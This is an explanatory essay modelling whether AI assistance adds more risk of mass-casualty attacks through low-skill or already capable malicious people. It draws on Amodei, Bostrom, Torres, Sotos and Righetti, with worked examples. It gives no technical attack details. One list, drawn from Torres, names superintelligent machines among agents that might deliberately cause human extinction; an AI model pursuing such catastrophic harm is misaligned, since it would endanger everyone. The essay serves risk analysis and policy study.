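# How AI assistance changes the threat from a small, skewed population of malicious actors

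## Intent, ability and uplift: the question and its terms

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems answer technical questions, write software and, increasingly, carry out long tasks without supervision. They can also do this for people who want to cause harm. Such people are a small part of any population, and they differ enormously from one another. Most commit one or two crimes, while a few commit a great many. Very few want to kill on a large scale, and fewer still would know how. If AI helps all of them, does most of the added danger come from people with a strong wish to cause harm but little skill, whom AI could make dangerous for the first time, or from people who were already dangerous?

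The intent and the ability to do harm both predate AI. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) point out that societies prevent deliberate harm partly by making it impossible, as when police intercept an attack, and partly by making it undesirable, as when the prospect of prison puts people off. Interception works against ability, meaning the skill, knowledge and resources a person can bring to a harmful act. Deterrence works against intent, meaning a person's willingness to carry out a given harm, including how strong that willingness is and how long it lasts. AI mostly changes ability, but changes in ability can also affect intent. Shah and colleagues argue that more destructive power gives people more reason to attack, and that help with evading surveillance would weaken deterrence, though AI may help the police as well.

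### Four quantities

Arguments about dangerous people often slide between how many there are, how often each one offends, how able each one is and how bad each attack is. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, keep these apart by splitting the risk from a given type of cyberattack into factors that multiply:

expected harm per year = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per successful attempt

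The same split works for other crimes and for terrorism. The number of actors depends on how many people have the intent, but it can be smaller because people who expect to fail may never try. AI could therefore add attackers without changing anyone's intent. Attempts per actor correspond roughly to what criminologists call offending frequency (lambda, λ), the number of offences an active offender commits in a year. Ability mainly affects the chance of success. Severity is the harm done by one offence or attack.

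In a skewed distribution, a small share of people accounts for a large share of the total. Each of the four quantities can be skewed. Most people have no intent to kill strangers, for example, and a few have a great deal, and skill in virology is distributed the same way. But skew in one quantity does not imply skew in another. A prolific shoplifter may steal two hundred times a year and never take anything worth much, while a mass murderer typically attacks once. Criminologists have found that a small minority of people receive most convictions. They call a person with many offences a chronic offender, and the classic cut-off is five or more police contacts before adulthood. The finding is about how often people offend, and it doesn't show whether chronic offenders could carry out a sophisticated attack or would want to.

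Mixing up the quantities can produce badly wrong totals. If 90 of 100 attackers each make ten attacks a year that do one unit of harm apiece, and the other ten each make a single attack that does 100 units, the total harm is 1,900 units. Someone who multiplies the average person's number of attacks (9.1) by the average person's severity (10.9) and then by 100 people gets about 9,900, roughly five times the true total, because the people who attack most often do the least harm per attack.

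### Thin and heavy tails

How much the most extreme people matter depends on the shape of the distribution. Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* opens by comparing human heights, which cluster around a typical value, with city sizes, which don't. The tallest man on record was 4.8 times as tall as the shortest, while the largest city in the United States in 2000 had at least 150,000 times the population of the smallest town. A distribution has a heavy tail when its extreme values become rarer more slowly than exponentially, so that they can dominate the total.

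If 1,000 offenders commit 10,000 offences a year and the counts follow an exponential distribution, the usual dividing line between thin and heavy tails, then the number of offenders who reach a given count halves with every seven further offences. About half commit seven or more, a quarter commit 14 or more and an eighth commit 21 or more. The top 1%, ten people, commit about 560 offences, or 5.6% of the total. Under a Pareto distribution, the number of offenders who reach a given count falls by a fixed proportion each time the count doubles. *Foundations of Descriptive and Inferential Statistics* (2013) gives an index of about 1.16 for the version that produces the familiar rule that 20% of people hold 80% of the total. With that index, the top ten people commit about 5,300 offences, or 53%.

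The difference affects whose uplift matters. Suppose AI doubled the number of offences committed by anyone who used it. In the exponential case, giving it to the ten most active offenders adds 560 offences, and giving it to the 800 least active adds about 4,800. In the Pareto case, the same two choices add 5,300 and 2,000, so the tail alone can change which group's uplift adds more offences. Doubling doesn't fit people who commit no offences because they lack the skill, since it would leave them at zero.

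People use "heavy-tailed" loosely in this debate, often to mean only that a few people do most of the damage. The exponential case comes close to that, since its top fifth commits 52% of the offences, but it has no heavy tail. Statisticians also differ on the definition, and some reserve the term for distributions with infinite variance. The quantity being measured matters too. The number of people one attack can kill has a much higher ceiling than the number of burglaries one person can commit in a year, which is fairly limited. Newman includes the intensity of wars, measured by battle deaths, among the quantities that may follow a power law (the family that includes the Pareto distribution).

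Even with plentiful data, the tail is hard to measure. Newman generated a million random numbers from a power law with an exponent of 2.5, then estimated the exponent with the common method of fitting a straight line to a logarithmic plot. The result was 2.26, an error that would raise the top 1%'s estimated share of the total from 22% to 39%. Records of mass-casualty attacks contain far fewer than a million cases, so precise claims about their tail deserve some suspicion.

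### What counts as uplift

Uplift is the gain in a person's chance of success, speed or scale from using AI, compared with the tools they would otherwise have. A chatbot that repeats a textbook gives little uplift to someone who could easily have found the textbook. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing people who have a model with people who have search engines, public documents and ordinary software. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attack planning in which the comparison group had a traditional search engine.

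The ordinary tools keep changing, however, and an evaluator has to decide whether the baseline should change with them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities, used a fixed baseline. It set a threshold for biological and chemical threats by how much a model helps "novice" actors compared with the tools available in 2021, according to the wording quoted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the document. The company was rewriting the framework again in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The choice of baseline can determine a study's result. If each of five successive models makes a novice 20% more likely to succeed than the model before, five studies that each use the previous model as the baseline will all report a modest gain, while a study with its baseline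 fixed before the first model will report that the chance of success is about 2.5 times as high.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) documents that organisations define "uplift" differently. RAND, a research institute, has counted any increase in human performance from access to AI. The UK AI Safety Institute has used the word to mean help to bad actors with harmful tasks, and OpenAI has sometimes used it to mean the improvement of one model over its predecessor. Two studies that both report uplift may therefore have measured different things.

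Uplift can be measured as a ratio or as a difference. Vaccaro and colleagues use a ratio, dividing performance with AI by performance without it. A novice whose chance of success goes from 1% to 5% has a ratio of 5, and an expert who goes from 60% to 90% has a ratio of only 1.5. But in a hundred attempts the novice gains four successes and the expert gains thirty. Novices can therefore have the largest ratio even when AI adds more harm by helping experts. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) argues that states and similarly equipped groups may get less relative uplift, but that modest improvements could matter more in absolute terms because these groups have the specialist staff and laboratories to use them.

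AI can add to harm through three effects. One is to raise a person's ability past a threshold, the least ability with which a given attack can succeed. Someone below the threshold fails however often they try, so the denominator of their ratio is zero. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the resulting infinity as a "novel-capability flag" that calls for the closest scrutiny. To cross the threshold, the person needs help with every step they cannot manage alone. If an attack needs laboratory work that they cannot do, better planning leaves their chance of success at zero.

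AI can also let people work faster or at larger scale, which raises the number of attempts or victims without anyone having to learn a new kind of attack. Murray and colleagues call the increase in the number of attacks "volume uplift". It seems to be common already. *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (2026) cites OpenAI's reports that malicious users often use AI to speed up methods they already had.

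The remaining effect is greater severity, where an attacker does more harm with each success. Murray and colleagues' term "target uplift" includes the ability to attack larger, more valuable and better defended victims. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* draws a related distinction between "High" capabilities, which could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" capabilities, which could open unprecedented ones. The same assistance may affect people differently. A tool that writes working attack software might enable a beginner to carry out an attack they otherwise couldn't, but only save a professional a few hours.

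A low-skill actor is someone who could not carry out a given attack without help, and a capable actor is someone who could carry out that attack, or a smaller version of it, without AI. Both labels depend on the attack, so a competent fraudster is a capable actor in fraud but a low-skill actor in biology. A low-skill actor may still have some relevant training. For the biological part of their study, Gupta and colleagues required participants to have completed at least one college course in a relevant life science, and excluded anyone with a finished biology degree or equivalent experience.

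Ability also has several parts, and AI may not raise them equally. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes attackers by technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time horizon. A chatbot can supply a good deal of knowledge, but it is less clear how one could supply a trusted accomplice or the patience to work for two years. Patience is also arguably part of intent rather than ability.

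### Three answers

Some argue that AI assistance matters most when it helps low-skill actors. More people want to cause a disaster than know how to, so a tool that gives even a few of them the ability is dangerous. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has particularly stressed this danger. Others argue that capable actors gain most, because they can tell good advice from bad, already have equipment and contacts, and have more existing ability to build on. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) found that AI coding help in the cybercrime underground went largely to people who were already skilled. Still others doubt that ability is the main limit. Almost anyone could carry out many kinds of crude attack, but hardly anyone does, which suggests that a lack of intent, and of the patience to see a plan through, limits harm more than a lack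 of skill does.

One of these answers might hold for fraud and another for biological weapons. In nine models of different cyberattacks, Murray and colleagues found no uniform tendency for AI to help low-level or high-level attackers more. They got their estimates partly from human experts and partly from language models playing the role of experts, and they advise against using the exact figures for decisions. Still, the lack of a uniform pattern is a reason to distrust any single answer for all kinds of harm.

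Several kinds of evidence bear on the question, and each is incomplete. Formal models show which assumptions favour which answer, but not whether those assumptions hold. Studies of criminal careers follow people for decades and show how concentrated offending is and how long the willingness to offend lasts, though mostly for ordinary crime. Natural experiments, in which an outside change makes a crime easier or harder, give more direct evidence on barriers because researchers can see whether offenders respond. Records of terrorism and mass killing show who tried, and sometimes why they failed, but miss everyone who gave up beforehand. Controlled trials can isolate the effect of AI by giving it to only some participants, but those participants are volunteers with no wish to hurt anyone. Forum posts, banned accounts and recorded intrusions provide evidence about real offenders, but only those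 who talk or get caught. For attacks that nobody has yet carried out, there is little evidence beyond expert estimates, and experts disagree.

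## The argument that AI joins motive to ability

Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of January 2026, makes a case for worrying about low-skill actors that comes down to four steps:

1. Killing a huge number of people takes both motive and ability.
2. Very few people have the ability, because it takes years of training and a lot of discipline.
3. Those few mostly have good careers, stable personalities and plenty to lose, so they are probably less likely than other people to have the motive.
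4. AI could give the ability to people who already have the motive.

If all four are right, mass killing by individuals would become more likely even if nobody's motives changed. Amodei contrasts a disturbed loner, who can carry out a school shooting but can't release a plague, with a molecular biologist, who might manage the plague but almost certainly doesn't want to. AI would raise the loner to the biologist's level of ability. Amodei envisions a system that coaches an average person for weeks or months and helps fix whatever goes wrong, as technical support does for people who can't repair their own computers.

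Biology worries him most because a contagious agent spreads by itself, while defenders have to organise detection, vaccination and treatment for whole populations. The blog post *The pessimist* (2026) quotes remarks from July 2026 in which he repeated the point. He wrote that capable models might quickly use widely available materials to turn pandemic-level viruses into weapons, whereas defence would take years even in the best case.

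### From Joy to Amodei

Amodei traces the worry to the computer scientist Bill Joy, whose essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* appeared in Wired in April 2000. Joy pointed out that nuclear weapons required rare materials and secret information, and biological and chemical weapons programmes tended to need large-scale work. He expected that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would need neither large facilities nor rare materials, so individuals and small groups could misuse them. Joy wanted society to give up whole areas of technology, which Amodei thinks goes too far.

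Joy was concerned with how much equipment and secrecy an attack requires. The philosopher Toby Ord later argued that as more people gain access to a technique, the chance grows that one of them is malicious. *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* (Thorstad, 2023) quotes and criticises this passage. Ord's reasoning applies even if experts are just as likely as anyone else to want a massacre. Amodei adds that if years of study and a career weed out most people who would like to kill strangers, then the people who gain the ability through AI are more dangerous, on average, than those who already had it.

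Amodei says only that ability and motive "may" be negatively correlated, and he gives examples rather than data. He also acknowledges that many terrorists are fairly well educated. He answers that difficult attacks select for skill. If only very able people can succeed, everyone who succeeds will be very able, however rare the motive is among such people. This reasoning is sound, but it only covers difficult attacks. Many terrorist attacks need little skill, so selection for skill can't explain why the people behind them went to university. Torres (2016), in *Agential Risks*, reports that well-educated, technologically literate men are the largest group in the Earth Liberation Front, a radical environmentalist movement. Perhaps education is a poor proxy for what Amodei means, which is closer to stability and having a future to lose. For now the negative correlation is a plausible guess, and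 without it only Ord's weaker version of the argument remains.

Whether AI would supply the ability to cause mass harm is also open to doubt. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, asks whether there are "recipes for ruin", which are simple, cheap and immensely destructive procedures that governments could hardly control. Nobody knows, and he thinks the answer depends partly on accidents of history, such as which pathogens human immune systems can already fight off. If every method of mass killing requires some material that governments can restrict, as nuclear weapons do, then better advice won't help a loner much. Thorstad similarly argues against Ord that showing some group wants a catastrophe doesn't show that biotechnology will let it cause one.

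Even if AI spreads the ability, it probably won't reach everyone at once. In January 2026 Amodei thought that models without safeguards were close to being able to guide someone with a degree in science or engineering, but not biology, through the whole process of making a biological weapon. Someone who has finished a degree and probably has a career resembles the virologist more than the loner. Gupta and colleagues argue that for people with no relevant training, obstacles at every stage would make success implausible even with a highly capable model. So the first people to gain the ability may be nearly as stable as the experts, and the correlation would break down gradually, though at the current pace of AI progress that might take only a few years.

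### Who belongs to the apocalyptic residual

In his 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the people at the centre of this argument the "apocalyptic residual", meaning actors who "would act in ways that destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves". He counts civilisation as devastated if at least 15% of the world's population dies, or if world output falls by more than half for over a decade. He says the world has a Type-1 vulnerability if some technology is so destructive and so easy to use that, with today's limited policing, the residual makes such devastation extremely likely.

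The easier a weapon is to make, the less destructive it has to be to threaten civilisation. If five semi-skilled people could build one small nuclear bomb with a year's work, Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive. If the same effort produced a pathogen that killed billions, civilisation would probably last only a few years. If anyone could easily make a bomb that destroyed a city, no one person could bring down civilisation, but hundreds of people might each destroy a city. Those people needn't want civilisation to end. Bostrom's list of their motives includes revenge, extortion, delusion and curiosity, so in practice he counts a wider group than his definition suggests.

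He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would be undeterred by any threat of punishment. In a population of eight billion, that would be more than 8,000 people. The figure is a judgement, as nobody has counted such people.

Bostrom also argues that halving the residual might cut the risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many attackers a future technology would require. Suppose the residual has 8,000 members, and the number required is as likely to be between one and ten as between ten and 100, or between 100 and 1,000, and so on. Cutting the residual to 4,000 helps only if the technology requires between 4,000 and 8,000 attackers, which is about 8% of the cases in which 8,000 would be enough. By the same reasoning, doubling the number of attackers would raise the risk only a little. But AI could far more than double that number if it gave hundreds of millions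 of people a skill that only a few thousand experts now have.

Torres tries to say who these people are by asking who would press a "doomsday button" if everyone had one. Anyone who aims at human extinction must be willing to die and must also want everybody else dead. That excludes most political terrorists, who need a population to liberate or rule. Torres lists five kinds of agent that might deliberately cause extinction or lasting collapse:

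- superintelligent machines
- "idiosyncratic" actors with a private grudge, such as school shooters who come to hate the whole world
- ecoterrorists
- religious terrorists, above all apocalyptic ones
- rogue states, which are more likely to cripple civilisation than to end the species

The idiosyncratic group is arguably the largest, and it is the closest to Amodei's disturbed loners. Torres found no notable group that had sought both its own death and everyone else's. *Who would destroy the world?* (Torres, 2016) adds negative utilitarians, who believe morality is about minimising suffering. Some versions of that view imply that ending humanity would be right.

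Torres (2023), in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, instead sorts dangerous agents by whether they aim to kill a large part of humanity, destroy civilisation, set off global violence or cause extinction. The distinction matters when people cite examples such as the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. Ord writes that the cult sought the destruction of humanity, and Thorstad says this is false. Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*, describe the cult's goal as starting an apocalyptic war.

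Kallenborn and Ackerman consider it almost certain that, among eight billion people, at least a handful want to exterminate humanity. They find some comfort in how much harder an attack on that scale is for one person than for a group. Members of a group usually have to share the motive, and few ideologies lead to it. AI could weaken this protection by doing the work of the specialists a lone misanthrope lacks, who would then not have to find others who agreed. Kallenborn and Ackerman judged it extremely unlikely that terrorists would cause harm on this scale in the near to medium term, but they wrote in 2023, when models were far weaker.

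Membership of the residual is also a matter of degree. Some people might give money anonymously but not risk prison, and others might act only if they were confident of success. In *Out-of-distribution Bioattacks*, Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting engineered pandemics, describes the extreme case of people who believe the planet would be better off without humans, either for the sake of animals and ecosystems or to end suffering. To them, an attack that killed thousands would be pure loss, since it would cause misery and leave humanity in place. They have no reason to attack until killing everyone becomes feasible, so even a complete record of past attacks wouldn't include them.

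Kaufman's attackers don't fit Amodei's picture very well. Kaufman thinks such views are disproportionately common among serious, engineering-minded people, some of them careful enough to work in secret for years. If so, motive and ability go together in this group, and AI would mostly help people who were already quite skilled. There is little evidence that such attackers exist. Kallenborn and Ackerman cite a 1989 article in a radical environmentalist journal that called for research on a virus to eliminate only humans, but they know of no violent group that has explicitly adopted negative utilitarianism. People who care about ecosystems might also hesitate to release an engineered pathogen that could evolve and spread to other species.

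### Patience, and whether once is enough

Amodei thinks the best objection to his argument, though he has rarely seen it raised, is that disturbed people might not use biological weapons even if AI made it possible. Such an attack could well infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular victims, and doesn't suit many violent people's military-style fantasies. It might also take months, and most of them lack the patience for that. Amodei adds that methods of murder go in and out of fashion. Serial killing was common in the 1970s and 1980s, and mass shootings became more common later, apparently because killers copied one another rather than because of any new technology.

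He replies that motives can change for any reason or none, and that ideological terrorists, unlike most disturbed loners, often do prepare for a long time. He adds that even if the motive to kill as many people as possible is extremely rare, "it only has to materialize once".

That last reply isn't enough to support the argument without some estimate of the rate of successful attacks. Amodei speaks of risk added up over millions of people and a few years, so suppose AI gives five million people the ability for five years, or 25 million person-years. The chance of at least one successful attack would reach 10% at a yearly rate of about one per 240 million able people. At ten times that rate the chance is 65%, and at a tenth of it the chance is 1%, though most people would call all three rates "extremely rare".

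The patience objection is therefore stronger than Amodei allows. If only one would-be attacker in a hundred could finish the work, the 65% risk would fall to about 1%. For an attack to happen, the motive has to arise in someone who keeps it for months and then succeeds.

Amodei could answer that even a small risk of an enormous disaster is unacceptable. A 1% chance of a million deaths is 10,000 deaths on average, which is a good reason to put a lot of effort into prevention without waiting for a precise rate. But we still wouldn't know whether low-skill actors are the main danger, because a single malicious virologist would also be enough to cause such a disaster.

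The rate may not stay constant. If killers copy one another, a first successful attack could inspire more, and Bostrom expects the same after somebody destroys a city. AI might also affect the motive. Several threat-assessment specialists told Mother Jones (2026) that chatbots can speed up violent thinking as well as planning, and one said that getting technical information for a plan gives people "a feeling of power". OpenAI and other companies deny that their products cause harm. If the specialists are right, a chatbot could stop some people from losing interest, which would weaken the patience objection.

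### People who are already able

Most of the biosecurity experts interviewed for Transformer's early 2026 article *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* were more worried about sophisticated actors than about novices. With AI's help, a disgruntled virology postdoc is more likely to build a biological weapon than an untrained person who wants to hurt people. Amodei partly agrees, writing that AI may let people with expertise cause destruction on an even larger scale than before.

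The postdoc comparison is between individuals, but the total danger also depends on how many people of each kind there are. When it comes to seizing power, Amodei worries most about powerful actors, because it takes enough strength to overcome everyone else. For destruction, he argues that if attack is much easier than defence, defenders have to stop the most numerous threats, which are likely to be small actors. That argument depends on the greater number of low-skill people outweighing their lower chance of finishing an attack and succeeding. Neither Amodei nor the experts in Transformer's article give figures for this.

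Transformer offers some reassurance about experts. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in the biological and biomedical sciences, yet biological attacks are extremely rare, and the deadliest in modern American history killed five people. Amodei's supporters can read this as evidence that ability and motive are negatively correlated, because the people with the ability don't seem to have the motive. But the record is also consistent with the sceptics' view that hardly anyone has the motive, whatever their skills.

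It is also much too short to establish the rate. Ten thousand graduates a year for 25 years add up to about three million person-years after the degree. Even if every graduate could have carried out a mass-casualty attack, which is far from true, the absence of any such attack would rule out only rates above about one in a million per graduate per year. The rate that produced a 10% risk in the example above was 240 times lower. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history, which makes it hard to tell whether lack of knowledge is what stops people.

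The two worries call for different precautions. Bostrom notes that a dangerous technology may at first be usable only by specialists in a particular kind of laboratory. During that period, closer screening of the people who apply to work there could significantly reduce the risk and allow time to develop other defences. Such screening makes sense against capable actors, who are few and mostly work for institutions that can check them. It helps much less once an average person can do the same work at home with AI.

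## A model of uplift across a skewed population

A simple model can show how many low-skill attackers there would have to be, and how often they would have to succeed, for Amodei or his critics to be right. Most of the inputs are guesses, but some conclusions hold across a wide range of them.

### Sotos's two-parameter model

One of the simplest models comes from the debate about why nobody has heard from extraterrestrials. In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, Sotos (2017) asked how long a civilisation would last once biotechnology gave thousands or millions of individuals the power to end it. In his model, E entities (people or groups) have that power, and each uses it with probability P in any given year.

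The chance that one entity does nothing disastrous in a year is 1 − P. If the entities act independently, the chance that all of them hold back for a year is (1 − P)^E, so the chance that civilisation survives for y years is

C(y) = (1 − P)^(E × y)

The median lifetime is the value of y at which C(y) equals one half. Taking logarithms gives E × y × ln(1 − P) = −ln 2. When P is small, ln(1 − P) is very close to −P, so

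median lifetime ≈ ln 2 / (E × P) ≈ 0.69 / (E × P)

With 10,000 entities and a P of one in a million, the median survival time is about 69 years. Civilisation would have only a 37% chance of lasting a century, even though each entity would have a one-in-10,000 chance of attacking in that time.

Only the product of E and P matters here. A hundred people who each have a one-in-10,000 chance of ending civilisation this year are as dangerous as 10,000 people who each have a one-in-a-million chance. Sotos also points out that when P varies between entities, more spread around the same average means shorter survival. In the extreme case, a single entity with a P of 1 ends civilisation within a year, however harmless the others are. In less extreme cases the effect can be tiny. If one of the 10,000 entities carried the whole yearly risk of 1% and the rest carried none, median survival time would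 fall from 69.3 years to 69.0.

Treating AI simply as an increase in E assumes that the people it adds are as likely to attack, and to succeed, as the people who were there before. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) takes this approach to engineered pandemics, arguing that the danger is proportional to the number of people with the skills and access to make one, so that orders of magnitude more skilled people would mean orders of magnitude more risk. In Sotos's model, the assumption keeps P the same, so raising E from 10,000 to a million would cut the median lifetime from 69 years to about eight months.

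### Neither number stays fixed

In a draft paper, *The Probability of a Global Catastrophe*, Shovelain and Turchin (2018) call Sotos's assumption of a stable number of agents and no technological progress "unfounded". As dangerous technologies get cheaper, more people can afford them, and as they get more powerful, each person who has them becomes more dangerous. When Shovelain and Turchin let the number of agents grow exponentially, the accumulated risk rises from about 1% to about 99% in ten years, a period they call a "dangerous decade".

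Their formula exaggerates the speed. It multiplies the latest number of agents by the whole time elapsed, as if all of them had been there from the start, and its growth rate doubles the number of agents every 17 months rather than the intended two years. With both errors corrected, the same rise takes about 17 years. Even so, if Sotos's 10,000 entities doubled every two years, the median lifetime would fall from 69 years to about nine. Making each entity a tenth as dangerous would then add only six or seven years, compared with more than 600 if E stayed constant.

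In their main calculations, Shovelain and Turchin give every agent the same probability and deliberately leave out motives, though they note that some actors may be more likely than others to create a dangerous AI. Sotos concedes that E and P are unlikely to be constant, and suggests dividing the population into groups, each with its own E and P, and adding up the risks.

Dividing the population in this way can greatly change the answer. Suppose again that AI raises the number of able entities from 10,000 to a million. If the newcomers are each a hundred times less likely than the original 10,000 to end civilisation, its median lifetime falls from 69 years to 35. If they are each ten times more likely, perhaps because years of training no longer filter out people with murderous intentions, it falls to less than four weeks. The number of people who could carry out an attack is therefore a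 poor measure of the danger without some idea of who they are.

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that in a country of 100 million adults, one in a million intends to carry out a mass-casualty attack and one in 10,000 is able to. That makes 100 people with the intent and 10,000 with the ability. If intent and ability are independent, the expected number of people with both is 10,000 divided by a million, or 0.01. There is therefore about a 1% chance that the country contains even one such person. Amodei's argument suggests that able people are less likely to have the intent. If they are a tenth as likely as the average adult to have it, the expected number is 0.001.

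Now suppose AI gives one adult in 100 the ability. Since 100 people have intent, the expected number with both intent and ability rises to about 1. That is a hundredfold increase if intent and ability were independent before AI, and a thousandfold increase if they were negatively correlated.

The country ends up with almost the same number of dangerous people in both cases, although the thousandfold increase sounds more alarming. A negative correlation between ability and intent means that fewer people had both before AI. It barely changes the number afterwards, because nearly everyone who then has both gained the ability from AI. Amodei's least certain premise therefore matters mainly for how much AI changes the danger.

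The calculation so far assumes that everyone with both intent and ability completes an attack. In practice, people lose interest, make mistakes or get caught. Suppose that only 1% of the newly able people with intent complete an attack, while 50% of the skilled ones do. Under negative correlation, the expected number of completed attacks before AI was 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005. The newly able add about 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099, which brings the total to 0.0104. Expected attacks therefore rise about 21-fold instead of a thousandfold. If intent and ability were independent, they would rise only about threefold.

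A 1% completion rate is plausible even for people whom AI has supposedly made able, because an attack can have many steps and many people would give up early. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) calculates the chance that a cyberattack succeeds by multiplying the chances of success at each phase. By this method, a novice with a 90% chance at nine steps and a 10% chance at a tenth would succeed about 4% of the time. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates that among would-be attackers who put in a month's work, about 32% would keep going for three months and 8% for a year. If 32% persist and 4% of those succeed, roughly 1% complete an attack.

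AI might raise the figure by shortening the work. By the same estimates, if it cut a year's work to three months, four times as many people would finish, even if nobody became more patient. The 50% for skilled attackers may also be too generous, since Righetti assumes that experts persist no longer than anyone else, but acknowledges that they might persist longer if they expect to succeed.

### Adding severity

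Suppose a novice's attack does one unit of harm and a skilled attacker's does 100. AI leaves the novice's attack at one unit but raises the skilled attacker's to 1,000. Under negative correlation, the newly able novices add 0.0099 × 1, or about 0.01 units of expected harm, and the skilled attackers add 0.0005 × (1,000 − 100), or 0.45 units. Skilled attackers therefore account for about 98% of the added harm, although they carry out only about 5% of the attacks.

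If AI instead makes every attack do 1,000 units of harm, whatever the attacker's skill, the skilled attackers still add 0.45 units, but the newly able attackers now add about 9.9. The newly able add more only because their lack of skill no longer limits the damage; their number and determination are unchanged.

The table repeats the calculation for different relationships between intent and ability. "Skill still matters" means a novice's attack does one unit of harm, and "skill stops mattering" means it does 1,000.

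| Intent among skilled people | Completed attacks before AI | Completed attacks with AI | Harm added by the skilled | Harm added by the newly able, if skill still matters | Harm added by the newly able, if skill stops mattering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the usual rate | 0.0005 | 0.0104 | 0.45 | 0.01 | 9.9 |
| The usual rate | 0.005 | 0.0149 | 4.5 | 0.01 | 9.9 |
| Ten times the usual rate | 0.05 | 0.0599 | 45 | 0.01 | 9.9 |

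### When each group adds more harm

If skill and intent are negatively correlated, the newly able complete about 20 attacks for each one by a skilled person. They outnumber skilled people 99 to 1, are ten times as likely to have the intent, and are a fiftieth as likely to finish an attack (99 × 10 ÷ 50 ≈ 20). AI adds 900 units of harm to each skilled attack, so the newly able add more harm in total if each of their attacks does more than about 45 units (900 ÷ 20).

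That is less than half the harm a skilled attacker could do without AI. For low-skill actors to become the main source of added danger, AI would only need to bring them near the level of an expert today, not the level of an expert who also has AI. If skilled people have the usual rate of intent, the break-even point rises to about 450 units. If they have ten times the usual rate, skilled people add more harm than low-skill actors even when every attack is equally severe.

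Which group adds more harm also depends on how many of the newly able people with intent finish an attack, and on whether severity still depends on skill. Suppose intent and ability are negatively correlated. If every attack does 1,000 units of harm, the skilled attackers add more only if fewer than about one in 2,200 of these newly able people finish. If a novice's attack does one unit and a skilled attacker's still does 1,000, the newly able add more only if over 45% of them finish, which seems very unlikely for an attack that takes months.

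This may explain why people who study different kinds of harm disagree. A contagious pathogen spreads by itself, so after a successful release the death toll might depend fairly little on who released it. Someone breaking into a company's network has to choose a valuable target, move through the system and find a way to profit, and skill could affect the damage at every step. But a skilled biologist might choose or make a deadlier pathogen than a novice could, so skill may still affect severity in biology.

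Modelers can easily leave out the link by accident. Anterola and colleagues model cyberattacks by tier of attacker, from low-skill criminals to the most capable states. In their central calculations, AI raises the number of attempts in every tier and the chance of success in the three lower tiers, while the harm per successful attack stays the same. These calculations leave out any increase in the harm skilled attackers do per success, which accounts for all of the skilled group's added harm in the worked example. Anterola and colleagues also give a more general formula that allows for this increase, and they say that their inputs are their own illustrative estimates.

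### A published model with different assumptions

Righetti, a researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, has a more detailed population model of the danger that an individual or a group of up to five people deliberately starts an epidemic. He divides people with enough money to attempt it into three groups by education. In his main scenario, AI substantially improves the technical and practical abilities of people with science or engineering degrees and somewhat improves those of the others. The table shows where the added attacks come from, based on multiplying his central estimates.

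| Group | People with the means | Able to succeed, before → with AI | Yearly attempts per million able people, before → with AI | Share of added attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology doctorates with laboratory training | 150,000 | 20,000 → 40,000 | 0.3 → 0.3 | 12% |
| Science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 52,000 → 572,000 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 67% |
| Others | 200 million | 52,000 → 520,000 | 0.01 → 0.02 | 20% |

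Righetti's own simulations, which allow for uncertainty in each input, give somewhat lower totals of 89,000 able people before AI and 981,000 with it. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.05%. The number of able people grows elevenfold but the risk grows only sevenfold, because most of the newly able people are less inclined to attack than those who were already able.

Righetti reverses Amodei's premise by assuming that people with biology doctorates are ten times as likely to make an attempt as science graduates, and 30 times as likely as everyone else. He reasons that experts are more aware that such an attack is possible, and that people are more likely to try something they expect to work. He also mentions Bruce Ivins, the anthrax researcher whom the FBI suspected of the 2001 letter attacks. Because newcomers would also be more likely to try if they expected to succeed,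 he doubles their attempt rates once AI improves their chances.

Even with this assumption in favour of experts, people without biology doctorates account for almost nine-tenths of the added attacks. The share of all attacks by people with those doctorates falls from about three-quarters to about a fifth. Two-thirds of the added attacks come from science and engineering graduates, rather than Amodei's average people. These graduates start with more relevant knowledge, and Righetti expects AI to help them more.

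The ranking again depends on severity. Righetti uses the same average death toll for every group, but suggests that future work might use a higher one for more sophisticated attackers. If attacks by people with biology doctorates killed about seven times as many people on average as attacks by the other two groups, the doctorate holders would add as much harm as those groups combined. A sevenfold difference in the average isn't far-fetched for epidemics, where death tolls range from thousands to many millions.

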